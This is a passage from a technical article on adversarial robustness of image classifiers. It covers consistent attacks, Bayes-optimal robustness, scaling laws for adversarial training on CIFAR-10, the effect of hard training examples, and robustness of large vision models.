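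ε‖ŵ⊥‖₂ ≥ |⟨ŵ, x⟩|.

For other norms, the left-hand side becomes ε times the smallest value of ‖ŵ⊥ − μw*‖_q over all real numbers μ, where q is the index of the dual norm. In every norm, the left-hand side depends on the learned weights only through their perpendicular part, ŵ⊥. If ŵ points along w*, no consistent attack exists, however large ε is.

Suppose w* = (1, 0), ŵ = (4, 3) and x = (0.3, −0.2). The true score is 0.3 and the learned score is 0.6, so the classifier is right. A consistent attack can change only the second coordinate, and it needs a perturbation of length 0.6/3 = 0.2 to reach the learned boundary. An unrestricted attack needs only 0.6/5 = 0.12. This shorter attack lowers the true score from 0.3 to 0.204, so it preserves the correct label but is not consistent. Vilucchio and colleagues note that their condition is stricter than preserving the label, which makes their error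 measures lower bounds on the damage from label-preserving attacks.

They compare ordinary robust error with two new measures. The consistent robust error is the share of inputs that the classifier gets wrong under the worst perturbation that keeps the true score fixed. The consistent boundary error counts only correct answers that a consistent attack can overturn. As in the split of ordinary robust error by Tanner and colleagues,

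consistent robust error = standard error + consistent boundary error,

and robust error is at least as large as consistent robust error.

### One alignment, two errors

The simplest case has d independent normal coordinates with variance 1/d, so a typical input has length 1. Both weight vectors have length √d, and their alignment m is the cosine of the angle between them. The learned score then has a standard normal distribution, and ŵ⊥ has length √(d(1 − m²)). The share of inputs for which an ℓ2 consistent attack exists is

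2Φ(ε√d · √(1 − m²)) − 1.

If the labels contain no noise, the standard error is arccos(m)/π. The next table applies these formulas to d = 10,000 and ε = 0.01, a perturbation 1% as long as a typical input.

| Alignment m | Standard error | Inputs with a consistent attack | Consistent boundary error | Consistent robust error | Robust error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 33.3% | 61.4% | 36.3% | 69.6% | 74.5% |
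| 0.9 | 14.4% | 33.7% | 22.4% | 36.8% | 68.4% |
| 0.99 | 4.5% | 11.2% | 7.7% | 12.2% | 68.3% |
| 1 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 68.3% |

Robust error hardly changes between m = 0.9 and a perfect classifier, because an unrestricted attacker can push most inputs across the true boundary. Consistent robust error falls from 36.8% to zero over the same range. A researcher who measured only robust error would conclude that better weights do not help, and even a constant classifier would seem preferable, with a robust error of 50%.

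Standard error and the share of inputs with a consistent attack fall together because both depend on m. In this model, that share is about 2.5ε√d times the standard error for a well-aligned classifier, so we can calculate it from d, ε and the standard error without running an attack. Finite-sample error and vulnerability to consistent attacks therefore measure the same misalignment, and no experiment could remove one without the other.

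The relationship between standard error and the share of inputs with a consistent attack depends on the dimension. With 100 coordinates instead of 10,000 and the same ε, a classifier with m = 0.9 still has a standard error of 14.4%, but only 3.5% of inputs have a consistent attack.

The link between adversarial vulnerability and standard error can break when the inputs vary more in some directions than in others. Vilucchio and colleagues analyse data where the variance along the i-th direction is proportional to a negative power of i, and the first direction determines the label. They compare classifiers that have the same alignment but whose misdirected weight lies along different directions.

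Suppose there are 1,024 directions with variance proportional to 1/i, m = 0.5, and a budget of about 3% of the root-mean-square input length. If the misdirected weight is on the next ten directions, where inputs vary a lot, the standard error is 21.1%, and 9.3% of inputs have a consistent attack. If the same amount of weight is on the remaining 1,013 directions, the standard error is 3.7%, but 11.7% of inputs have a consistent attack. The second classifier is more accurate but also more vulnerable. Its wrong weights rarely matter on ordinary inputs, as in the earlier LDA example with one very small feature.

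### What more data can remove

Vilucchio and colleagues also calculate the errors of trained classifiers as n and d grow with n/d fixed. All three measures are lower when this ratio is higher. Robust error and consistent robust error are nearly equal when n/d is small, but consistent robust error falls faster as n/d rises. The table above suggests that this is because better weights cannot stop an attacker from crossing the true boundary. Simulations with 500 dimensions matched the theory.

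They divide the misalignment into two gaps. The algorithmic gap is the difference between an estimator's alignment and the best alignment any estimator could reach with the same sample. Better tuning or a different method can close it. The statistical gap is the misalignment that the best estimator still has.

If logistic regression reached m = 0.9 on some sample and the best estimator reached 0.95, switching to the best estimator would lower the share of inputs with a consistent attack from 33.7% to 24.5% in the earlier setting. Only more data could remove the remaining 24.5%. An inefficient head would thus contribute to the algorithmic gap, while the statistical gap comes from having too few samples.

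The best estimator's standard error eventually shrinks in proportion to d/n, but it never reaches zero if the true weights can take any value in a continuous range. If the weights are sparse or take only a few possible values, a learner may recover them exactly when n/d is above a threshold, and consistent attacks then disappear. Vilucchio and colleagues call these attacks irreducible only under the assumption of continuous weights.

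### More features than examples

The effect of overparameterisation is more complicated. Vilucchio and colleagues study it in a model where a hidden vector of d numbers determines the label and the learner sees p features, which are a noisy linear transformation of that vector. The attacker perturbs the hidden vector. Raising p relative to the number of training examples, n, gives the learner more weights to fit per example.

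According to the abstract of the paper's first version, more overparameterised models are more vulnerable to label-preserving perturbations. The result in the revised paper is more qualified. Over the plotted range of p/n, robust error and consistent boundary error stay about constant or rise slightly as p/n increases, while consistent robust error falls. Consistent robust error can fall even when consistent boundary error rises, because it includes standard error, which falls by more than boundary error rises.

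When the number of features is extremely large, the consistent measures reverse direction. The learned score becomes almost unrelated to the true score, so standard error approaches 50% and an attacker has fewer correct answers to overturn. Boundary error therefore falls even though the classifier is getting worse.

A two-layer network trained on the same kind of data showed the same pattern as the plotted range as p rose from 1,000 to 16,000. Vilucchio and colleagues also tried images of digits and footwear, which they labelled with a classifier they had trained so that they knew the true score. Boundary error again rose with overparameterisation, while consistent robust error rose or fell depending on the number of examples. A comparison of small and large models at a single sample size could therefore support either conclusion. The theory treats the feature transformation as fixed, so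 it does not cover networks that learn their features.

### A reference classifier in place of a true score

Real images have no known true score. Suggala, Prasad and colleagues (2019), in *Revisiting Adversarial Risk*, define adversarial vulnerability relative to a base classifier g, which could be human vision. A perturbation within the budget is adversarial for a classifier f if

- f and g agree on the original input,
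- g gives the original and the perturbed input the same label, and
- f gives the perturbed input a different label.

The adversarial risk of f is the share of inputs for which such a perturbation exists. Like consistent boundary error, it excludes mistakes on unperturbed inputs, but the perturbation only has to preserve g's label, not a score. In the example with ŵ = (4, 3), the shorter attack counts towards adversarial risk if g uses the true weights.

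If g is the Bayes classifier, its adversarial risk is zero because it cannot disagree with itself. It also has the lowest standard error, so the two goals do not conflict. Suggala and colleagues prove that when a learner can choose any classifier and has unlimited data, minimising standard error plus any multiple of adversarial risk always yields a Bayes classifier. If there is only one Bayes decision rule, ordinary training finds it without adversarial training.

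The data must also cover the inputs an attacker can reach. *Mathematical theory of deep learning* (2024) states that a Bayes classifier has no adversarial examples if the data fill the whole input space. If the data leave some regions empty, the classifier can have adversarial examples there, because wrong answers in those regions don't affect its standard error.

The result needs a margin condition under the usual definition of robust error, which allows the attacker to change the correct label too. The condition is that practically no input lies within ε of a point that the Bayes classifier labels differently. Suggala and colleagues illustrate this with inputs spread evenly over two squares 2 units apart. The label is +1 with probability 0.7 in one square and 0.3 in the other, so the Bayes error is 30%. They trained linear classifiers adversarially on 100,000 examples. The standard error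 stayed at 30% up to an ℓ∞ budget of 1, half the distance between the squares. With a larger budget, it could rise above 30% if training gave enough weight to the attack.

They cite user studies in which CIFAR-10 failed the margin condition for ℓ∞ perturbations larger than about 0.1, on pixel values from 0 to 1. They were still unsure whether the condition holds for the smaller perturbations commonly used.

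Ordinary training can miss the robust rule if the learner can choose only from a limited set of classifiers. Suppose 10,000 independent features with standard deviation 1 each have a mean of about 0.014 towards the correct class. The Bayes classifier adds them all up and is wrong on 7.9% of unperturbed inputs. A learner that may use only half of the features does best by adding up that half, and is wrong on 15.9%. An attacker can shift each feature this learner uses by 0.05 against the label and each feature it ignores by 0.05 in the opposite direction, which leaves the sum of all the features unchanged. The restricted classifier is then wrong on 99.4% of inputs, however much data it was trained on.

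A small estimation error can be just as harmful. Suppose the Bayes weights are zero for 10,000 irrelevant features, and the relevant features alone give an error of 0.13%. If the learner gives each irrelevant feature a weight of 0.01 or −0.01, and its weights on the relevant features are correct and have a total length of 3, the error on ordinary inputs rises only to 0.22%. But an attacker who shifts each irrelevant feature by 0.18 can cause a mistake on 99.8% of inputs. More data would shrink the stray weights, but they are hard to notice because they raise the ordinary error so little.

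Suppose the irrelevant features are always zero in the training data. Their weights then have no effect on the loss, so gradient descent leaves them at their random starting values. Suggala and colleagues prove that the result can be a Bayes classifier with an adversarial risk of at least 95%. Its error on unperturbed data is already as low as possible, and more data of the same kind cannot change the irrelevant weights. A small penalty on all weights would drive them to zero.

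The last two classifiers have the same kind of fault, and their standard error rates are very close to the minimum. Only the first of these two has a finite-sample problem. To tell them apart, one would have to train both on more data and see whether the vulnerability fell.

### Images with a known Bayes classifier

Richardson and Weiss (2020), in *A Bayes-Optimal View on Adversarial Examples*, ran tests of this kind on realistic images. They fitted a mixture of Gaussians to each class of face photographs or handwritten digits, then sampled new images from these mixtures. Each Gaussian varies along a few directions in image space, with a little noise added to each pixel. Because the mixtures give the exact probability density of any image, the Bayes classifier can compare the two classes directly. They built 12 face datasets, such as smiling against not smiling, and three digit datasets.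 The Bayes classifier was close to 100% accurate on all of them.

Whether the Bayes classifier was also robust depended on the noise. If all the Gaussians have the same small noise variance, the classifier in effect assigns an image to the class with the nearest plane of typical images. For almost every image, no perturbation shorter than half the smallest distance between planes of different classes then changes the predicted class, whatever the number of pixels. *Adversarial Examples Might be Avoidable* similarly derives robustness guarantees for data concentrated on a few low-dimensional linear subspaces.

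The Bayes classifier is fragile if one class varies much less than the other along some direction. For example, take two equally common one-dimensional Gaussian classes centred at zero, with standard deviations of 0.01 and 1. The Bayes classifier assigns everything between −0.03 and 0.03 to the narrow class and is wrong on only 1.3% of inputs, yet a shift of 0.04 can change the label of any input it assigns to that class. Whether such a shift is adversarial depends on the base classifier. It would be adversarial relative to a person who sees no difference, but not relative to the Bayes classifier itself.

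Richardson and Weiss made two versions of each face dataset, one with equal noise and one with unequal noise, which had an added component of much larger variance. They measured robustness as the average ℓ2 length of the perturbation needed to change a correct answer. Perturbations shorter than about 1.5 left the faces almost indistinguishable from the originals, while those around 3 made them look clearly different. When the Bayes classifier distinguished male from female faces, the average perturbation needed was 3.3 with equal noise and 0.9 with unequal noise.

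They then trained several classifiers on the equal-noise datasets, where the optimum is both accurate and robust. An RBF support vector machine scores an image by its similarity to training images, and its bandwidth sets how quickly that similarity falls with distance. The table gives the average perturbation for the task of telling smiling from not smiling.

| Classifier | Average ℓ2 perturbation |
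|---|---|
| Bayes classifier | 3.14 |
| RBF support vector machine | 2.23 |
| Convolutional network | 0.86 |
| Linear support vector machine | 0.58 |

The convolutional networks were accurate but fragile on all 15 datasets. The linear support vector machine is trained to maximise the margin, but it was fragile too because the optimal boundary is not linear. The version with an RBF kernel was robust if its bandwidth was not too large.

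Neither class overlap nor a fragile optimum can explain why the networks failed on these data. A lack of samples is also unlikely to explain it, because another learner found a fairly robust rule from the same training data. Richardson and Weiss therefore blame the learning method. They also tried TRADES, but the only setting that made the network robust also made it much less accurate than the RBF machine.

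They found the same failure on a much simpler problem, in which each class consisted of one face image plus independent noise, in 49,152 dimensions. These data meet LDA's assumptions exactly, and the Bayes classifier is a robust linear rule, but the convolutional network still learned a fragile one. Ilyas and colleagues had found a network to be robust on artificial data without non-robust features, but on these datasets, having a robust optimal classifier did not ensure that the trained network was robust.

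To test sample size directly, Richardson and Weiss trained networks on up to a million images and saw no significant gain in robustness. But the test could easily have missed a gain, because by the flat-boundary formula, five times as much data would increase the distance by only 12% to 24% for a classifier with a 1% error in noise. The network's perturbation distance would have to grow nearly fourfold to match the Bayes classifier's. The comparison with the RBF machine is better evidence, because both learners had the same data.

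That comparison does not show which part of the network makes it vulnerable. An RBF machine is a linear head on a fixed feature map, and this map stretches any perturbation by a factor of at most 1/s, where s is the bandwidth. The convolutional network learns its feature map and has no such limit. The two also differ in loss, optimiser and regularisation. A stronger attack could also reduce the measured distance for any of the trained classifiers, including the RBF machine.

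### What a separating experiment has to control

A test of sample size should change the number of independent training examples and nothing else that affects robust error. This is hard because many parts of training depend on that number. If the network learns its feature map and head from the same images, a larger sample changes both. To study the head alone, a researcher would have to train the feature map on separate data, freeze it, and vary only the sample used to fit the head.

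The number of training updates matters too. With batches of 100, a hundred passes over 5,000 images take 5,000 updates, while a hundred passes over 50,000 images take 50,000, so any improvement could come from the extra images or the extra updates. Richardson and Weiss generated new images at each update, so their runs with more data were also longer. This does not undermine their negative result, since neither change helped noticeably, but it would have made a positive result ambiguous.

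Regularisation is another confounder. A penalty that suits 1,000 examples may be much too strong or too weak for 100,000, so keeping it fixed can change the algorithmic gap along with the statistical one. Vilucchio and colleagues avoid this by retuning the penalty and the training budget for each sample size. The settings then differ between runs, but the comparison is between the best versions of one method.

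Each of the four suspected sources of robust error requires a different comparison, with the attack's norm, budget and strength held fixed.

| Suspected source | What to change | What to hold fixed | Result that would support it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Too few samples | Number of independent examples | Distribution, learner, tuning effort | Robust error falls as the sample grows |
| Inefficient head | Method of fitting the head | Sample and feature map | Another head is more robust, and its lead shrinks with more data |
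| Fragile features | Feature map | Distribution, sample for the head and method of fitting it | The difference remains with very large samples |
| Fragile distribution | Distance or overlap between classes | Budget, with the best rule recalculated each time | The lowest possible robust error changes |

Even then, the total robust error can be misleading, because a learner that seems to have stopped improving may already have reached the lowest robust error possible for the distribution. *A Notion of Uniqueness for the Adversarial Bayes Classifier* (2024) defines the adversarial Bayes classifier as a minimiser of robust error over all classifiers, and it may differ from the ordinary Bayes classifier. In the egg example the two coincide, with a robust error of 30.9%, so a shop at 31.5% could lower its robust error by at most 0.6 percentage points by weighing more eggs.

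Researchers can rarely do this calculation for natural images. *Are adversarial examples inevitable?* concludes that we cannot know the exact properties of real image distributions or the resulting limits on robustness. The true score is also unknown, so researchers cannot check whether an attack is consistent. They can ask people whether the label has changed, or choose a budget so small that the label probably stays the same, but neither method detects a small change in the score.

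The supply of images is also limited. A researcher can train on subsets of CIFAR-10 but cannot draw another million independent images from the process that produced it. Cropped and flipped copies are not independent examples, and photographs from another source may follow a different distribution. Adding either to the training set can therefore change the dependence between examples or their distribution, as well as the sample size.

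Richardson and Weiss sampled from fitted models, so they could draw as many images as they liked, but the images were somewhat blurred and the known optimal classifier was optimal only for the models. They repeated the comparison on real photographs, including ten pairs of CIFAR-10 classes, and the RBF machine was again the most robust. Its standard accuracy on the CIFAR-10 pairs was on average 7% lower than the convolutional network's. They had searched only briefly for good settings, and without a known Bayes classifier they could not tell whether robustness required this loss of accuracy or poor tuning caused it.

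## What larger training sets have done in practice

Extra images can be used for adversarial training or for ordinary training, and the effects are likely to differ. Ordinary training does not require the network's prediction for an image to stay the same when the image changes slightly, so adding data to it can improve robustness only indirectly.

Most of the evidence on adversarial training comes from CIFAR-10. The robust accuracies below use an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255 and, unless stated otherwise, are measured with AutoAttack.

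### From unlabelled photographs to generated images

CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images, so any more must come from elsewhere. In 2019, Yair Carmon and colleagues proposed robust self-training, in which an ordinary classifier labels extra images and a second network trains adversarially on both the original and extra images. This should work in the Gaussian model of Schmidt and colleagues, where most of the extra examples need no labels.

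In 2021, Sven Gowal and colleagues added images from a generative model to their training data. Their best network listed in *Auto-ART* (2026) is a WideResNet-70-16, a convolutional network named for its depth and width, with a robust accuracy of 66.10%. In 2023, Zekai Wang and colleagues reached 70.69% with the same architecture and images from a better generator, according to *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues, 2024). The gain of 4.6 points therefore can't be explained by a larger network, although other training details may have contributed.

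Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026) provide a closer comparison in *Regularizing Hard Examples Improves Adversarial Robustness*. They trained a smaller network, WideResNet-28-10, with TRADES on CIFAR-10 alone, and with robust self-training on CIFAR-10 plus a million generated images, which made the training set 21 times as large. With the added images, robust accuracy rose from 54.08% to 57.26% under an attack similar to AutoAttack, while standard accuracy fell slightly, from 85.66% to 84.82%.

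These gains do not prove that robust learning was short of samples, because generated images are not new independent samples. If the generator has learned only from the 50,000 training images, it adds no information about real photographs beyond those images and the assumptions built into it. The generator and classifier together are then another way of estimating a rule from the same 50,000 images.

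In Vilucchio and colleagues' terms, a gain from such images narrows the algorithmic gap but does not change the statistical gap. Adversarial training on CIFAR-10 alone evidently made poor use of its data. Unlabelled photographs, by contrast, add information, although they may follow a different distribution from the test images.

### Scaling laws for adversarial training

Bartoldson and colleagues trained eight WideResNets with 6 million to 316 million parameters on 5 million to 100 million generated images. The images came from seven generator settings of different quality, measured by the Fréchet inception distance (FID). FID compares the features of generated and real images and is zero for a perfect match. It ranged from 1.65 for the best setting to 35.54 for the worst.

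They then fitted a formula to the test loss:

loss = A/N^α + B/D^β + E,

where N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training images. The first term shrinks as the network grows and the second as the dataset grows. E is the loss that would remain with unlimited amounts of both. B and E also depend on the FID, so the formula can predict what better images would do. It gave accurate predictions for two generator settings that Bartoldson and colleagues had left out of the fit.

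Training compute is roughly proportional to N · D, where N is the size of the network and D is the number of images. An adversarial training step takes about nine times as much compute as an ordinary one, mainly because it includes a ten-step attack on each image. According to the formula, for good images, N should grow in proportion to compute^0.48 and D in proportion to compute^0.52. With ten times the compute, the network should therefore be about three times as large and trained on about 3.3 times as many images.

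With the worst images, a simpler fit gives exponents of 0.73 for network size and 0.27 for the number of images. The same tenfold increase in compute would then go toward a network 5.4 times as large but only 1.9 times as many images, because training on more poor images soon stops being a good use of compute.

The fits also implied that Wang and colleagues had used too large a network for their compute. Bartoldson and colleagues used the same amount of compute to train a network with 79 million parameters instead of 267 million, which allowed about 3.4 times as many training images. Robust accuracy rose from 70.69% to 71.59%. Their best network, a WideResNet-94-16 trained on 500 million samples, reached 73.71% robust accuracy and 93.68% standard accuracy. Another network reached 71.7% robust accuracy without training on any real photographs.

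Image quality, unlike quantity, changes the floor, E. The fitted floor is 0.56 for images with an FID of 1.76, already among the best available, and 0.48 for perfect images. With perfect images, 10²⁵ arithmetic operations would bring the loss down to 0.53, which the imperfect images could not reach with any amount of compute. But this comparison depends on the formula. A second formula, which allows for earlier overfitting on poor images, gives floors of 0.55 and 0.52.

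The effect of the number of images is harder to isolate. In the runs used to fit the scaling laws, the networks saw almost every image only once, so a run with more images also had more training updates, as in the million-image test of Richardson and Weiss. The D term therefore measures the combined benefit of more images and longer training. Separating the two would require keeping the number of updates fixed and varying how often each image repeats.

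### The predicted plateau

Bartoldson and colleagues predict that robust accuracy would level off near 90% with a perfect image generator and unlimited compute. They estimate that reaching human performance on the attacked images, which they also put at about 90%, would take around 10³⁰ operations, or about 3,000 years on 25,000 of the leading processors of the time. Their largest run used a little over 10²¹ operations, so the prediction extends the curve by nearly nine orders of magnitude and to an image quality that no generator has reached. A slightly different curve could fit the existing results about as well and level off at a different accuracy.

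They also looked into why accuracy might stop there. Their best network misclassified 2,629 of the 10,000 test images under AutoAttack, including some it got wrong without an attack. Three members of the research team tried to classify the attacked versions of these images and were right about 64% of the time on average. If they were right on all the other 7,371 images, their overall accuracy would be 90.46%.

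Bartoldson and colleagues judged 727 of the images invalid, meaning the attacked image no longer clearly showed its labelled class. An image counted as valid if at least two of the four raters labelled it correctly, or if one did so with high confidence. For 39% of the invalid images, most raters chose the same wrong class as the network. Without the invalid images, the network's robust accuracy would be 79.49%, and the human estimate would be 96.46%.

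Suggala and colleagues were unsure whether perturbations as small as 8/255 could change the correct label. If the ratings are right, such perturbations can change it for at least 7% of the test images. Some of the best networks' remaining robust error is then due to the images and the size of the perturbations allowed, and no amount of training data could remove it.

The 7% figure is rough, though. All three raters belonged to the research team, and the images are only 32 pixels wide. The raters also made mistakes on the unperturbed versions, so the attack didn't cause all of their errors. The share of invalid images also depends on which network is attacked. Attacks on robust networks tend to produce changes that also mislead people, while an undefended network usually fails after a change that a person would not notice.

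The agreement between the predicted plateau and the human estimate is suggestive, but both depend on large assumptions. The prediction extends a curve far beyond the data, and the human estimate assumes perfect human accuracy on nearly three quarters of the test set.

### The best results in 2026

The highest robust accuracy listed in Bunzel's *VanillaBench* (2026) is 75.28%, for MeanSparse, a WideResNet-94-16 with a standard accuracy of 93.6%. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) instead ranks the 73.71% network of Bartoldson and colleagues first on RobustBench, as did the leaderboard itself in April 2026. The rankings may differ because RobustBench can lower a network's score if an attack stronger than AutoAttack succeeds against it.

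On either figure, the best network is about 15 points below the predicted plateau, too far to test the prediction. The related prediction that progress would be slow has held up so far, since the record has risen by at most 1.6 points since 2024. But none of the 98 networks in Bunzel's comparison for this dataset and budget is from after 2024, so the slow progress may partly reflect a lack of new attempts.

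Larger training sets have also reduced the standard accuracy that networks appear to lose when trained for robustness. Standard accuracy has risen from about 87% in the 2018 network of Schmidt and colleagues to about 94% in the best current networks, and robust accuracy has risen from about 47% to about 74%. The two could not have risen together like this if the early loss of standard accuracy had come entirely from an unavoidable trade-off. Network size and training methods also changed, so the gains are not all due to data.

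A gap in standard accuracy remains. For 41 of these networks, Bunzel could look up the accuracy of the same architecture with ordinary training. The adversarially trained versions were 7.9 points less accurate on average, and the smallest difference was 2.2 points. MeanSparse is 5.9 points less accurate than the best ordinary classifier of any architecture, which reaches 99.5%. These gaps could still come from a trade-off in the distribution, from insufficient data, or from both.

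### When fewer images give a more robust network

Lee and colleagues found that removing a fifth of the training set affects a network's robustness differently depending on which fifth they remove, so sample size is not all that matters. They scored each CIFAR-10 image by how often a network misclassified it during training, then trained networks adversarially on different subsets.

| Training images | Standard accuracy | Robust accuracy |
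|---|---|---|
| All 50,000 | 87.19% | 51.80% |
| Without the 10,000 easiest | 87.27% | 49.71% |
| Without the 10,000 hardest | 84.70% | 53.36% |
| Only the 10,000 easiest | 61.63% | 39.56% |
| Only the 10,000 hardest | 19.92% | 8.68% |

Removing the hardest images raised robust accuracy by about 1.6 points and lowered standard accuracy by 2.5. Ordinary training on the hard images gave a standard accuracy of 77.60%, almost the same as training on the 10,000 easiest, so the hard images are not simply useless or mislabelled. Adversarial training on the same images gave a robust accuracy worse than guessing.

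Lee and colleagues think that adversarial training can fit the hardest images only by memorising them. The network resisted attacks on practically all of the 5,000 hardest images when they were in the training set, and on none of them when they were left out. Part of this difference follows from how the team chose the images, since a network that keeps getting an image wrong while training on it would probably also get it wrong without training on it.

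Lee and colleagues ran a more convincing test by giving the 5,000 hardest images random labels. Robust accuracy at the end of training fell only from 46.07% to 45.67%, so the correct labels had contributed almost nothing to it. Removing the images raised it to 48.81%.

Their theory adapts the Gaussian example of Tsipras and colleagues. A normal image has one strong coordinate that an attacker cannot reverse. A hard image lacks this coordinate but has another that looks equally strong in training but is weak on new images. Adversarial training divides its weight between the two coordinates in proportion to the numbers of normal and hard images.

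Lee and colleagues prove that robust accuracy falls as the number of hard images grows, but the proof requires the classifier to have a nonzero offset. The two classes are symmetric, so an offset of zero would be the natural choice. With a zero offset, the score of any test image depends on only one of the two weights, and changing that weight's size does not change the score's sign. The number of hard images would then have no effect on robust accuracy, so the experiments are better evidence than the theorem.

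The practical gains are also limited. Robust accuracy starts to decline once more than about 20% of the images are removed, and the benefit is smaller with smaller attack budgets. With TRADES, removing the hardest 10% raised robust accuracy from 54.08% to 54.64%. When Lee and colleagues removed the same number of images from every class, robust accuracy reached only 54.22%. Some of the benefit may therefore come from changing the mix of classes rather than from the difficulty of individual images.

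Keeping the hard images and letting the network be less certain about them works better than discarding them. Lee and colleagues lowered the target probability of the correct class in proportion to an image's difficulty, from 1 for the easiest image to 0.5 for the hardest. Robust accuracy rose from 51.80% to 54.03%, with almost no loss of standard accuracy. Lowering the targets of all images by about the same average amount gave only 51.99%. With a million generated images in the training set, the method's gain was only about half a point.

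Generated images may also help because a very large set of them avoids repetition. Ordinary adversarial training on CIFAR-10 shows the network the same hard images a hundred times or more, and Lee and colleagues saw robust test accuracy begin to drop just as the network started to fit them. A network that sees each generated image only once or twice has little opportunity to memorise it.

### Large models without adversarial training

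Models trained without adversarial examples have the largest training sets in computer vision. *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (Zimmerli, Aczel and colleagues, 2025) compares 36 such models, with training sets of 1.2 million to 22 billion images. They include CLIP models, which learn to match images with captions, and DINOv2 models, which learn from images without labels. The team fitted a linear head to the frozen features of a few models.

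The models were tested on ImageNet with six kinds of change: random shifts in colour and brightness, two families of geometric patterns laid over the picture, objects pasted onto artificial backgrounds, corruptions such as blur and fog, and artistic renditions of the same classes. The attack success rate is the share of correctly classified images that the model gets wrong after a change.

These changes have no perturbation budget, many are plainly visible, and nobody optimised them against the individual model. The results therefore measure how well a model handles unusual images, not its robust error. By the flat-boundary formula, a model that errs on only 10% of noisy copies of a 224 × 224 colour image can still have a boundary about 300 times closer to the image than those copies are.

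Across the 36 models, the average attack success rate fell by 3.2 percentage points for every tenfold increase in training data, and by 13.4 points for every tenfold increase in model size. But larger models usually had more training data, with a correlation of 0.59, so each of these slopes includes some of the other effect. When Zimmerli and colleagues fitted both at once, they obtained

attack success = 137.67 − 0.46 · log₁₀(images) − 12.53 · log₁₀(parameters).

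The effect of data nearly disappears in this fit. In the list of models, those trained on ten times as much data tend to be about 1.6 times as large. By the formula, that difference in size accounts for 2.7 of the original 3.2 points.

Data may matter more than the fitted slope suggests, because the models also differ in where their images come from. Many of the largest datasets are web crawls with little selection. At a billion images, the separate fits by Zimmerli and colleagues give models trained on web crawls an attack success rate about 6.6 points higher than the others. If the largest datasets are also the noisiest, a fit that ignores quality will underestimate the benefit of quantity. The next table compares the slope for data in the different fits with two pairs of models, where both models in a pair have the same architecture.

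| Comparison | Fall in attack success per tenfold increase in data |
|---|---|
| All 36 models, data alone | 3.2 points |
| All 36 models, data and model size together | 0.5 points |
| Web-crawled datasets only | 4.4 points |
| Other datasets only | 4.4 points |
| Two CLIP models from one data pipeline, 400 million and 2.5 billion images | 3.5 points |
| Two BEiTv2 models, 1.2 million and 14 million images | 5.0 points |

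The fits within each type of dataset do not control for model size, and there are only two pairs of models. But both pairs keep the architecture fixed and give an effect larger than 0.5 points, so a few points per tenfold increase seems more plausible, at least when the additional images are of similar quality.

The choice of images can matter more than their number. The largest DINOv2 model, trained on 142 million curated images, had the lowest attack success rate, 10.3%. The combined formula predicts about 20% for a model of its size and dataset. Two models trained on about 155 times as many images came close but did not beat it. DINOv2 also has a different training objective, so curation may not be the only reason for its low rate.

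Selecting training images can also create new weaknesses. One of four CLIP models with the same architecture was trained on two billion images that had passed a quality filter. It was among the best under slight colour changes, but the worst of the four under the heaviest geometric patterns. Zimmerli and colleagues suspect that the filter removed pictures of partly hidden objects.

Training on the attack itself helped more than any of these differences in scale. Zimmerli and colleagues took an ordinary ResNet50, trained on 1.2 million images, and trained it for three more epochs with a light geometric pattern over half of the images. Its accuracy rose from 26% to 87% on an easier ten-class task with a denser, more opaque pattern. A DINOv2 model with more than three times as many parameters and over 100 times as many training images reached about the same accuracy. But the ResNet50's robustness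 did not extend to patterns in colours it had not seen in training.
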